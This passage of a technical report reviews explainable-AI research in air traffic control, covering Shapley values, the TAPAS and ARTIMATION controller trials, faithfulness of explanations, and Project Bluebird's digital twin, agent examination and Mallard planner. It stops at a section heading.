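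Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the output. Suppose a model's conflict risk score is 0.2 with no inputs known, 0.5 with only the distance between two aircraft, 0.4 with only their closing speed, and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Distance adds | Closing speed adds |
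|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Closing speed first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In general, with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets in all, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

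In this example, distance alone adds 0.3 and closing speed alone adds 0.2. The other 0.2 of the rise appears only when the aircraft are both close and closing fast. Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs, which hides that the combination matters. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other flights. This can create impossible cases, such as a turboprop at 450 knots, and the model's outputs for those cases affect the explanation.

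A counterfactual describes what would happen if something were different. The difference can be in the action, as in "Without this turn, separation falls to 3 miles", or in the traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which the software turned aircraft A right because A would have lost separation with aircraft B, and would have done nothing if B had been 10 flight levels (1,000 feet) higher.

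The first counterfactual shows the controller what the turn achieves, even if the model selected the turn on some other basis. It needs only a prediction of where the aircraft will go, which a conventional program can calculate. The second gives information about the model, because engineers have to search for a change in the inputs that changes the model's output. Both will be wrong if the predicted paths are wrong, as they might be for the heavy long-haul flights.

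Visual displays can show any of this information on or beside the radar picture, for example by highlighting the aircraft that a turn avoids. Controllers can take in graphics faster than text, but the graphics may cover traffic they need to watch.

### TAPAS: planning a day ahead

The first TAPAS prototype was for flow managers, who keep the number of flights in each sector within its capacity. It looked for hotspots, where planned demand exceeded capacity by more than 10%, and proposed delaying flights on the ground or keeping them at lower levels. It used reinforcement learning, with each flight as a separate decision-maker, as Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. At every 10-minute step of a simulated day, a neural network chose whether to add up to 10 minutes to a flight's delay.

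Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, fitted a decision tree to the network's choices. For each flight, the tool listed the factors that favoured the chosen delay and those that favoured a different one. They report high fidelity, but they also found that the explanations could become very long and that people would struggle to understand them fully, because the problem involved around 7,000 flights, many of which affect one another.

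Staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic control provider, used the tool for three days, starting with a day of training. The test traffic came from busy days in 2019 that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Valle and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They drew their conclusions from observation, questionnaires and discussions, and report no scores.

The flow managers found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure. Although they were planning for the next day, they did not want to see each step the algorithm took to reach its solution. They thought this record would be more useful for training and certification. For their own work, they wanted to know how a plan would affect each sector, how many flights it would delay and how much delay it would save. They also wanted to trace those totals to individual flights.

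The tree explained one flight's delay at a time, but flow managers normally work sector by sector. The tool also solved many hotspots together, so flow managers had to accept or reject a plan as a whole. Thousands of faithful explanations of single delays would not have shown them whether the plan was good, or whether it favoured one airline or country, a point they considered important.

### TAPAS: resolving conflicts

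Several months later, ENAIRE controllers spent three days with the second prototype, which looked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead. Every 30 seconds it received new radar data and proposed a shortcut or a change of heading, level or speed. The researchers had trained it, again by reinforcement learning, on traffic from Barcelona's sectors but tested it in two sectors controlled from Madrid. The trial could have provided evidence of generalisation, but Valle and colleagues do not report how often the advice was right.

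This tool used a table instead of a separate program to explain the model. The table showed which aircraft were in conflict, when they would be closest and by how much they would breach the separation minimum, with a ranked list of solutions. Controllers quickly understood it, but found a three-dimensional map of the conflict no more informative than their radar screen. They preferred to see a single solution first, with the option of looking for others. The researchers moved the table from a second screen to the radar display so that controllers did not have to look away from the traffic.

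| | Flow management | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | The day before the flights | Up to 10 minutes |
| What the tool showed | A decision tree for each flight, every step of the solution, and charts of demand | Details of the conflict and a ranked list of solutions |
| What users wanted | Effects on sectors and total delay, traceable to single flights | The two flights, the time left, the closest distance, one solution, and when to resume the flight plan |
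| Software acts and a person monitors | Feasible | Opinions divided |

Flow managers and controllers were both more interested in what the advice would do to the traffic than in how the model had produced it. They differed mainly in how far they could look into the advice. A flow manager can question a total, trace it to particular flights and return to it an hour later, but a controller has other aircraft to watch, and the conflict changes while they read. According to Valle and colleagues, most controllers thought more information would not have improved the understanding they already had from experience. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* quotes the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, who compares advice to chess moves. He says that some need no explanation and others need a lot, but that beyond a certain point the explanation is too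 complex to help.

However, TAPAS did not isolate the effect of time pressure, because its two tools also differed in their users, tasks and kinds of explanation. The controllers who said they needed little more explanation had never seen one that described the model's reasoning.

The project's published conclusions also differ in emphasis. The SESAR Joint Undertaking said the flow-management trial confirmed that explainability is key to developing trust. Valle and colleagues conclude from both trials that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations, and that trust comes from seeing it work. These views are compatible if explanations matter mainly early on, and users did appreciate them during training but rarely consulted them once they understood the tool's approach.

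### When the software acts first

TAPAS tested three levels of automation from the European ATM Master Plan, which differ from EASA's. At levels 1 and 2, a person starts every action. At level 3, the software starts actions and a person monitors it, which is closer to EASA's Level 2 than to its Level 3.

Flow managers accepted level 3 without many explanations. They rely on EUROCONTROL's slot-allocation program, CASA, which assigns delays automatically. They cannot see how it works but trust it because, in their experience, it resolves the imbalances. Yet Kravaris and colleagues counted 99, 81 and 74 hotspots unresolved in Spanish airspace after the planned delays on three days in July 2019. Flow managers can deal with some of these on the day, so their trust may be reasonable. But people can become comfortable with a system through years of use without learning how well it performs.

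Controllers were divided about using level 3 for conflicts. They feared they would lose the skill to take over if they only monitored, and they wanted the system to warn them when it malfunctioned. The researchers made the prototype malfunction during some level 3 runs, and the controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves. Valle and colleagues had expected this because the participants were well trained. The participants had used the tool for three days, which was too short a time for their skills to fade.

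### ARTIMATION: three displays of the same kind of advice

ARTIMATION gave people conflict advice with and without an explanation of how the software had found it, a comparison that TAPAS lacked. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which uses no training data. It generates many possible sets of flight paths, scores them for conflicts, length and number of turns, and repeatedly combines and alters sets, mostly those with the best scores.

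In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe three displays. The "black box" drew the proposed paths and gave the order of the turns and the smallest distance between aircraft, one of the few facts that TAPAS's controllers wanted. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found acceptable path changes and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution in stages, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the solution would still work.

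The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at ENAC (the French civil aviation school), and 10 students about to start work at control centres. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and answered questions. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
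|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use the tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

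The third and fourth rows are the strongest evidence against the case for explanations. The heat map and storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm chose its solution, but people felt they understood this equally well without them. The explanations also made the solution itself seem harder to understand.

Nearly all the published averages are multiples of one ninth (4.56 is 41/9 rounded, for example), which suggests that they come from nine people instead of 21. However, the statistical tests that Hurter and colleagues report for the whole group are consistent with these averages. Participants understood the black box better than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and found it more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly between displays. Afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the 10 students preferred the black box.

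Participants said the heat map could hide important information on the radar. They also said the storyboard took so long to read that a controller might lose track of the rest of the traffic. The minimum study time of 30 seconds was longer than the average warning of 26 seconds in the PASS study. As in MAHALO's trials, participants had only one conflict to solve, so the extra reading would probably have bothered them more in a busy sector.

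The heat map and storyboard were at a disadvantage because they were unfamiliar, while the black box resembled tools that controllers already used. Some students liked the heat map because it let them work out their own solution and allow for things the algorithm ignored, such as turbulence. Many participants thought the fuller displays would be useful in training, but two warned that trainees might copy the software before developing their own strategies.

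A later analysis, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), complicates these results. It compared the black box and heat map using brain recordings from the same 21 people. An index of mental workload, which compares electrical activity at the front and back of the head, was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). This could mean that the heat map made the problem easier or that people thought about it less.

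Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). Hurter and colleagues had earlier found the opposite using the same two questions. The stated preferences of 17 of the 21 participants support Hurter and colleagues' result, and Cartocci and colleagues call their own findings exploratory.

ARTIMATION's other tool predicted take-off delays, a less urgent task. Its explanations came from three programs, including SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one case at a time. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, nine people took part in an offline test. They saw bars showing which inputs lengthened or shortened each predicted delay. They criticised all three programs because the chosen inputs had little relevance to their work, a problem that more time to read the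 explanations would not solve.

### When controllers want to know why

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that criticism (ATCO is short for air traffic control officer). The researchers considered it a mistake to design explanations before asking controllers about them, so they interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years' experience. They imagined a busy sector in which software detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. They then considered 11 situations in which they might want an explanation.

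| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the advice | 6 of 8 |
| Asking why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8, and only on request |

When the advice matched their own plan, all eight controllers would have accepted it, and seven wanted no explanation. This fits the argument for conformance, since familiar advice leaves less to explain. When the advice differed from their plan, they were more evenly split on whether they wanted an explanation. Some thought it might reveal something they had missed, while others had already decided to reject the advice and saw no reason to spend more time on it.

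Controllers most often wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. When they ranked the 11 situations, writing reports and talking to supervisors came last on average, and ensuring safety came first. Differences across the whole ranking could be due to chance (p = 0.098), but the controllers gave sensible reasons. Reports and discussions with supervisors do not directly affect how well they handle live traffic, and controllers have time to read explanations during them.

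Responses from eight people to an imaginary tool can show why controllers might want explanations, but not how often they would use them. The results do agree with those of TAPAS and ARTIMATION on timing, since *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) also recommends giving controllers such information at quieter times, when there are no conflicts.

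### Explaining software that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to explain because each action depends on rewards the model expects much later. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a chapter they posted openly in July 2026, trained a network to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, it could turn 5 degrees left or right or continue straight ahead. They explained its behaviour with a saliency map, which shows how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each input:

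saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here, s is the list of inputs and Q_max is the estimated value of the best action. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest saliency. Later, the distance to the target had the highest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the network first prioritising safety and then reaching its destination.

The method does not establish that reading, though it is a natural one. The formula measures what changes the value of the best action, not what makes that action better than the others. To explain a left turn, engineers would need the difference between the values of turning left and turning right. The chapter also describes only one position for the no-fly zone. If the zone never moved during training, the network could not learn how the zone's position matters, and its sensitivity to those coordinates may be largely accidental. No controllers took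 part in the study.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Project Bluebird, a British research partnership that includes NATS. Controllers were asked to think aloud while they watched two programs control simulated traffic. One, Hawk, follows written rules, and the other, Falcon, searches for the best combined plan for all the aircraft. Neither used reinforcement learning. For any flight, the display highlighted the other aircraft that had affected the program's decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned paths.

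The display helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk flagged an aircraft as a risk because the one behind it was faster, but only by 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered Hawk far too cautious. They found Falcon harder to follow because it showed plans for many flights at once. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part.

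### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. A surrogate or saliency map can be convincing without being faithful, and controllers have no practical way to tell. Engineers can measure a surrogate's fidelity separately for rare and important decisions, and can have the software withhold an explanation whenever the surrogate and the model disagree. Withholding these explanations removes the clearest failures, but not cases where the surrogate and the model give the same answer for different reasons.

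Explaining the traffic instead of the model avoids much of the problem. When TAPAS's table showed that two aircraft would pass 3 miles apart, a controller could check this against the radar picture or a conventional tool. But the table would be little help to an investigator who needs to know why the model proposed a bad turn. Operational and development explainability therefore need different methods here.

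Even a faithful explanation can mislead. ARTIMATION's heat map accurately represented the algorithm's search because it used paths the algorithm had examined. But where green and red areas overlapped, an aircraft could pass safely only if another aircraft also changed course. A controller who took green to mean "safe" and moved only one of the two could cause the conflict that the advice was supposed to prevent.

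### Trust in wrong advice

Explanations may also make people accept advice they should reject. None of these trials measured this directly, but several results suggest the concern is realistic. TAPAS's controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with as long as the solutions resolved the conflict. Some of ARTIMATION's participants, mostly students, began to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something else. Its participants also warned that controllers who trusted such a tool might stop checking its advice.

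The Bluebird study provides some evidence of the opposite effect. The display showed which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant, which gave controllers a good reason to trust Hawk less. Procter and colleagues conclude that such information helps people judge whether the software is trustworthy but does not guarantee that they will trust it. However, these controllers were only watching and could give their full attention to the software's mistakes.

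Ratings of helpfulness cannot establish whether an explanation actually helps. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system liked seeing the proposed manoeuvre compared with an alternative. One said the comparison made the proposal easier to accept, which is an advantage only if the proposal is right. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), also outside aviation, used a better test by asking participants to predict what a group of trained agents would do. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with an older kind.

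A trial with some deliberately wrong advice would be more direct. Suppose controllers receive 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones. Without explanations they accept 72 of the good and 5 of the bad, and with them they accept 86 and 8. The rise in total acceptance from 77 to 94 could be mistaken for a success, even though controllers now accept 80% of the bad advice instead of 50%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, researchers would need about 40 bad proposals with explanations and 40 without. If one proposal in ten is bad, the trial would need 800 proposals in total, and such frequent errors may make controllers unusually suspicious. At a more realistic rate of one in 100, it would need 8,000. Researchers could start with simulator exercises where errors are more common than in real work, as long as they do not assume that controllers would be equally alert at work.

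### The cost in attention

Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when a controller must decide very quickly, because controllers then compare the software's solution with their own, which adds to their workload. They would use explanations in training, when checking a new tool and when reviewing unexpected behaviour afterwards. Cartocci and colleagues' brain recordings are the main evidence that a picture can reduce effort during the task, but the screen showed only one conflict, so the researchers could not measure what people would have missed elsewhere.

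Several of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations on request. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. This would keep the screen clear, and controllers could use it when they had time. But they would have to suspect a problem first, and seven of the eight said they would see no need to ask when the advice matched their own plan. The advice could match because the software and the controller had both overlooked the same aircraft. If the software automatically highlighted the aircraft it had considered, the controller would have a chance to notice that one was missing.

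## Project Bluebird: examining AI agents as trainee controllers

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It produced the display that helped controllers notice Hawk's excessive caution. It also develops AI agents for en-route control, which are programs that choose instructions for aircraft themselves. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts work on the project, and the agents might eventually advise controllers.

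Recorded traffic does not show what would have happened if the controller had given a different instruction, so agents have to practise in a simulator. Four papers from January 2026 describe the simulator, the argument that it is realistic, an examination based on NATS's course for trainee controllers, and an agent called Mallard that records why it chose each instruction.

### A simulator of London's upper airspace

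The simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that draws on data from the original. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The twin covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre, and researchers choose which of them an agent will control. It replays recorded traffic outside the chosen sectors and simulates an aircraft's flight once it enters one. The agent sees a wind forecast, as a controller would, but not the "true" wind in which the aircraft fly. Simulated pilots can respond late.

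To calculate climbs and descents, the twin starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. Without its temperature correction, BADA's rate of climb is

dh/dt = f × (T − D)V / (mg)

where T is thrust, D drag, V airspeed, m mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and f the share of spare power that goes into gaining height instead of speed. Suppose a 65-tonne aircraft flies at 200 metres a second with 40,000 newtons more thrust than drag. If f is 1, it climbs at about 2,500 feet a minute. If the surplus thrust is 10% smaller, it climbs 250 feet a minute more slowly, and after four minutes it is 1,000 feet lower, which is the whole vertical separation minimum.

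BADA gives one answer for each aircraft type, but aircraft of the same type differ in weight, airline procedures and pilots' habits. The twin therefore replaces BADA's airspeed, its thrust in climbs and its drag in descents with curves learned from past flights. For drag at height h, the curve is

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve, each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from it, and each α determines how much of that pattern to add. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws the α values at random from a distribution that matches past flights of that aircraft type. The energy equation still applies, which keeps the simulated flights physically plausible.

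This randomness is meant to help agents generalise. If every aircraft of one type always climbed at 2,500 feet a minute, an agent could learn to send it over another with exactly 1,000 feet to spare. In real traffic, an aircraft that climbed more slowly would then break the separation minimum. Pepper and colleagues add that a safety test should include unlikely but possible climb rates and pilot delays.

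The twin does not yet adjust its predictions to an individual aircraft's behaviour on radar. If heavy long-haul flights share an aircraft type with lighter ones, the twin will simulate slow climbs about as often as they occurred in the past. An agent will therefore have encountered slow-climbing aircraft, but its simulated failure rate will be too low if they become a larger share of traffic.

### How faithful the simulator is

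An agent trained in a simulator generalises only as far as the simulator is faithful. For a finished agent, this has a simple mathematical form:

R_real ≤ R_sim + Δ

R_real and R_sim are the agent's failure rates in reality and in the simulator, and Δ is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in reality and its probability in the simulator. More hours of simulation make the estimate of R_sim more precise but do not reduce Δ.

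*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for the twin's realism as a structured argument. It makes four main claims, each dependent on the one before: the input data are accurate, the virtual airspace matches the data, the predicted flights match recorded ones, and agents can be tested properly in the twin. These contain narrower claims, such as one about descending Boeing 737-800s, each with its evidence, assumptions and reasons.

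Working through the data this way reveals small errors. For example, the operational system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make the simulated aircraft leave its level too early. The researchers correct the record by using radar data to find when the real aircraft began to descend. They also list simplifications, such as treating an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as one to fly at exactly that speed.

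Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is fit for purpose, and part of their argument is a list of evidence still to be collected. They also call for live monitoring that would warn agents when traffic leaves the twin's declared limits, so that the agents could hand back control.

The published measurements are encouraging but limited. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's single best prediction with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending 737-800s, the average error in descent rate was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and the average airspeed error was 17 knots, compared with 23. But an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height.

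The test week also falls within the period that Keane and colleagues give for the training data, July to September 2019. If the model trained on some of those flights, the result partly measures how well it fits data it has already seen. Even if it did not, a week from the same summer is weak evidence of how the model would perform in winter or on traffic since the pandemic.

The researchers also used flights kept out of training to check whether the simulated flights vary as much as real ones. For the time a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, so at some elapsed time the share of simulated flights that have levelled off differs from the real share by almost 16 percentage points. Δ must be at least this large, so the inequality alone could not rule out a real failure rate of almost 16% for an agent that never failed in the simulator.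 The real rate would probably be far lower, because most differences in descent time do not cause a conflict, but showing this requires evidence about conflicts. The researchers have not set a maximum acceptable distance.

For the examination, the twin must reproduce exercises from the simulator at NATS's training college. To test this, the researchers gave the twin the instructions that real trainees had issued and compared aircraft positions in the two systems every six seconds. Instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. In the three exercises used for the examination, the average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles and 10 to 37 feet.

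In the worst of the three, however, about 8% of aircraft exceeded a threshold, and the researchers had to check by hand that this had not created or removed a conflict. The thresholds apply to each aircraft separately. If two aircraft were each misplaced by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them could be wrong by 5 miles, the full separation minimum.

Close agreement with the college simulator is also no evidence of agreement with real traffic, because the simulated aircraft do not vary unpredictably as real ones do. An agent could pass the examination without facing the uncertainty that the probabilistic twin was built to represent.

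### The examination

NATS's Basic course, the first stage of a trainee's practical training, lasts five months. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with people playing the pilots, and then sit unseen assessed exercises. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for machines, holding 15 workshops in which controllers and instructors decided what to include (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

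Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit. For the examination, an agent controls traffic in three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

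To test whether instructors mark consistently, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 replayed runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The correlation between two instructors' rankings averaged 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. By a standard formula, averaging seven instructors' marks would raise reliability to about 0.9. The examination instead uses an instructor's report and an assessor's review, so a borderline grade could depend partly on who observed the run.

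Hawk, which follows written rules, and Falcon, which searches for the best combined plan, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

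In an account published by CANSO, the project team blamed one agent's failure on a lack of processing power and considered its underlying design sound. For Hawk, the instructors' written comments were more useful than the grades. After January, Hawk's developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position in advance and give more priority to agreed exit levels. In August, every aircraft left at the right level.

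Part of this improvement may be specific to the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three assessed exercises, so Hawk probably repeated exercises on which its developers had already received detailed comments. This is the same problem as adjusting a model after seeing its test score. Keane and colleagues report that trainees can receive any of 12 versions of the assessment, and using a new version for each attempt would solve this problem.

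The results are also not yet evidence about machine learning, because neither Hawk nor Falcon learned its behaviour from data and the project has published no examination grades for its reinforcement-learning agent.

### Safety faults without a loss of separation

Both agents would have scored perfectly on a count of separation losses, but assessors failed them on safety because trainees must ensure separation as well as maintain it. That means aircraft must remain safe even if the controller gives no further instructions and the wind, the pilot's response or the climb rate differs from what the controller expected.

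Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000, across the path of aircraft B at 34,000. A is predicted to be 8 miles past B when it reaches B's level. If the controller clears A straight to 36,000 feet and the prediction is right, the aircraft stay separated. But if A climbs faster than predicted, it may reach 34,000 feet while B is still close. A trainee should therefore clear A to 33,000 feet first and allow the rest of the climb after the two have passed. Both methods can end without a loss of separation, and a metric based only on outcomes would then score them the same.

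The assessor's comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon also left aircraft without assured separation in several situations. Its search favours highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn, which may explain some of its low marks for controlling. Those marks could reflect an unfamiliar style as well as poor control, since controllers in MAHALO also sometimes disliked efficient advice. The safety marks are harder to attribute to style, because a plan that fails when one aircraft climbs quickly is fragile whether a person or an agent made it.

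The project has since developed a measure of "technical safety", which tests whether aircraft would stay separated if they received no further instructions, allowing wide margins for uncertainty. Developers can use it on every run, but it began as an instructor's judgement. If developers also train agents to score well on it, instructors will need to keep checking that a high score still means safe control.

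### How Mallard plans

Mallard also follows written rules, but it tests its plans in the twin before giving instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a design still in development and reports early tests on a few simple exercises, but no examination result.

Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles on either side of its centre line, so aircraft in opposite lanes are 7 miles apart. If each stays within a mile of its lane, they remain at least 5 miles apart. The navigation standard, RNAV 1, requires that accuracy for only 95% of flying time, so 5 miles of separation is not guaranteed. The lanes simplify planning because Mallard chooses between a few lanes and levels instead of dozens of headings.

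It plans as follows:

1. It drafts an efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, ignoring conflicts.
2. It simulates all the plans together for up to an hour, with normal conditions and with different winds and pilot delays.
3. It also simulates a loss of radio contact, in which aircraft continue on their last instructions for 15 minutes.
4. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movements, relative headings and relative speeds, which gives 36 classes.
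5. It finds the part of each plan that caused the conflict and replaces it with the first strategy on a ranked list for that class. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, this might be a lane change for both.
6. It simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains, it tries to solve that one too, up to three in a row. If this fails, it goes back and tries the next strategy on the list.
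7. It accepts the first plan that is free of conflicts. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

To avoid repeatedly making and undoing changes, Mallard may not reverse a change while the conflict that prompted it persists. For example, after moving an aircraft right, Mallard may move that aircraft further right but not back to the left until the other aircraft has passed.

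The radio check makes Mallard ensure separation in roughly the sense that instructors require. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, and the plan is to move them into separate lanes in five minutes. If the radio fails after four, they will meet. Mallard therefore treats the plan as unsafe and has to act sooner or choose another solution. This caution may cause unnecessary changes. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close by 225 miles in 15 minutes, and Mallard could intervene well before a controller's tactical tool would normally show the conflict, at five to eight minutes.

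The reliability of the wind and pilot delay tests depends on how many cases were simulated and how realistic they were, but the paper does not give the number of cases. If Mallard tried 100 random variations of a plan and found no loss of separation, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 3%, even in a perfect simulator.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle. With six strategies at each step, a search three conflicts deep can require 259 simulations of the sector (1 + 6 + 36 + 216). Pepper and colleagues report that the twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so each simulated hour of traffic takes 72 seconds and all 259 simulations would take more than five hours. Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Most searches should end much earlier, and a simpler prediction model would run faster, but the paper reports no timings.

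With a limit of three, Mallard's search also fails if it finds four unsolved conflicts at once, even if each is easy to solve. Developers can raise the limit, but each extra level multiplies the longest possible search by about six.

### Tracing a decision instead of explaining it afterwards

Mallard stores each instruction with the condition that triggers it and the condition that shows it is complete. For example, it might instruct an aircraft to rejoin its route once it has passed the other aircraft in the conflict. Each instruction belongs to a manoeuvre, which belongs to a strategy chosen for a particular class of conflict. An investigator can trace a turn back through these links to the conflict that prompted it and replay the alternatives that Mallard rejected. Because the conditions depend on the aircraft's positions rather than the time, the plan still makes sense if a headwind delays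 one of the aircraft.

Mallard records the steps that produced each decision, so the record is faithful by construction. A learned policy has no such record, so engineers have to explain its decisions afterwards with methods such as surrogate models and saliency maps, and these explanations may not match the decisions' real basis. Mallard's record is a major advantage for development explainability because an engineer who finds a bad decision can also find the rule to change.

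The record can show that Mallard tried a descent before a climb because the list ranks descents higher, but it does not explain the ranking, which rests on the judgement of the experts who wrote the list. Mallard also stops at the first acceptable plan, so the record cannot show that the chosen plan was better than the untried ones. The predicted conflict may also come from the twin's learned model of climbs and descents, so, as with AISA's conflict module, the prediction may not be fully traceable even when the decision based on it is.

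During live work, the proposed operational display would show only the planned paths, the points where Mallard intends to act, and any conflicts. The detailed history would be kept for training and later review. TAPAS's users asked for a similar division. UK controllers who went through examples found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, but nobody has yet tested the displays with controllers in a formal study.

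This transparency comes from limiting what Mallard can do. It solves conflicts two aircraft at a time with strategies from its list, and it is unsuitable when storms force aircraft off the fixed routes. A learned policy might handle more situations, but engineers would find it much harder to identify the ones it could not handle.

### The live shadow trial

The next planned test was a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data but its instructions do not reach aircraft. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, said that the project aimed to run such trials before it ended in 2026 and to compare the agents' decisions with controllers' decisions, as reported in Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. Aerospace America also described a 2026 experiment with real-time data. Keane and colleagues wrote in their January paper that the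 project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the software to use it.

By early December 2026, no public report of the trial or its results had appeared. CANSO's account mentions a "live trial", but this seems to mean the simulator examination. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent passes the examination and then advises a controller on live traffic.

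The twin already has other uses. In autumn 2025, NATS used the technology to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Project Bluebird also has an open-source version, *BluebirdATC*, that lets outside researchers test their own agents.

A shadow trial would show how an agent handles late, missing or inconsistent data, which recorded traffic can hide. It would give weaker evidence of how well the agent controls traffic, because real aircraft follow the real controller. If the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves on course, the researchers can let the twin simulate the turned aircraft from then on, but the result again depends on the twin's fidelity. They can instead return to the real traffic after each instruction, but this tests only single decisions and not whether a whole plan works.

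If an agent's solution differed from the controller's, it would not necessarily be wrong, since competent controllers often solve the same conflict differently. Instructors would have to judge the differences, as they do in the examination.

### What a pass would show about a machine

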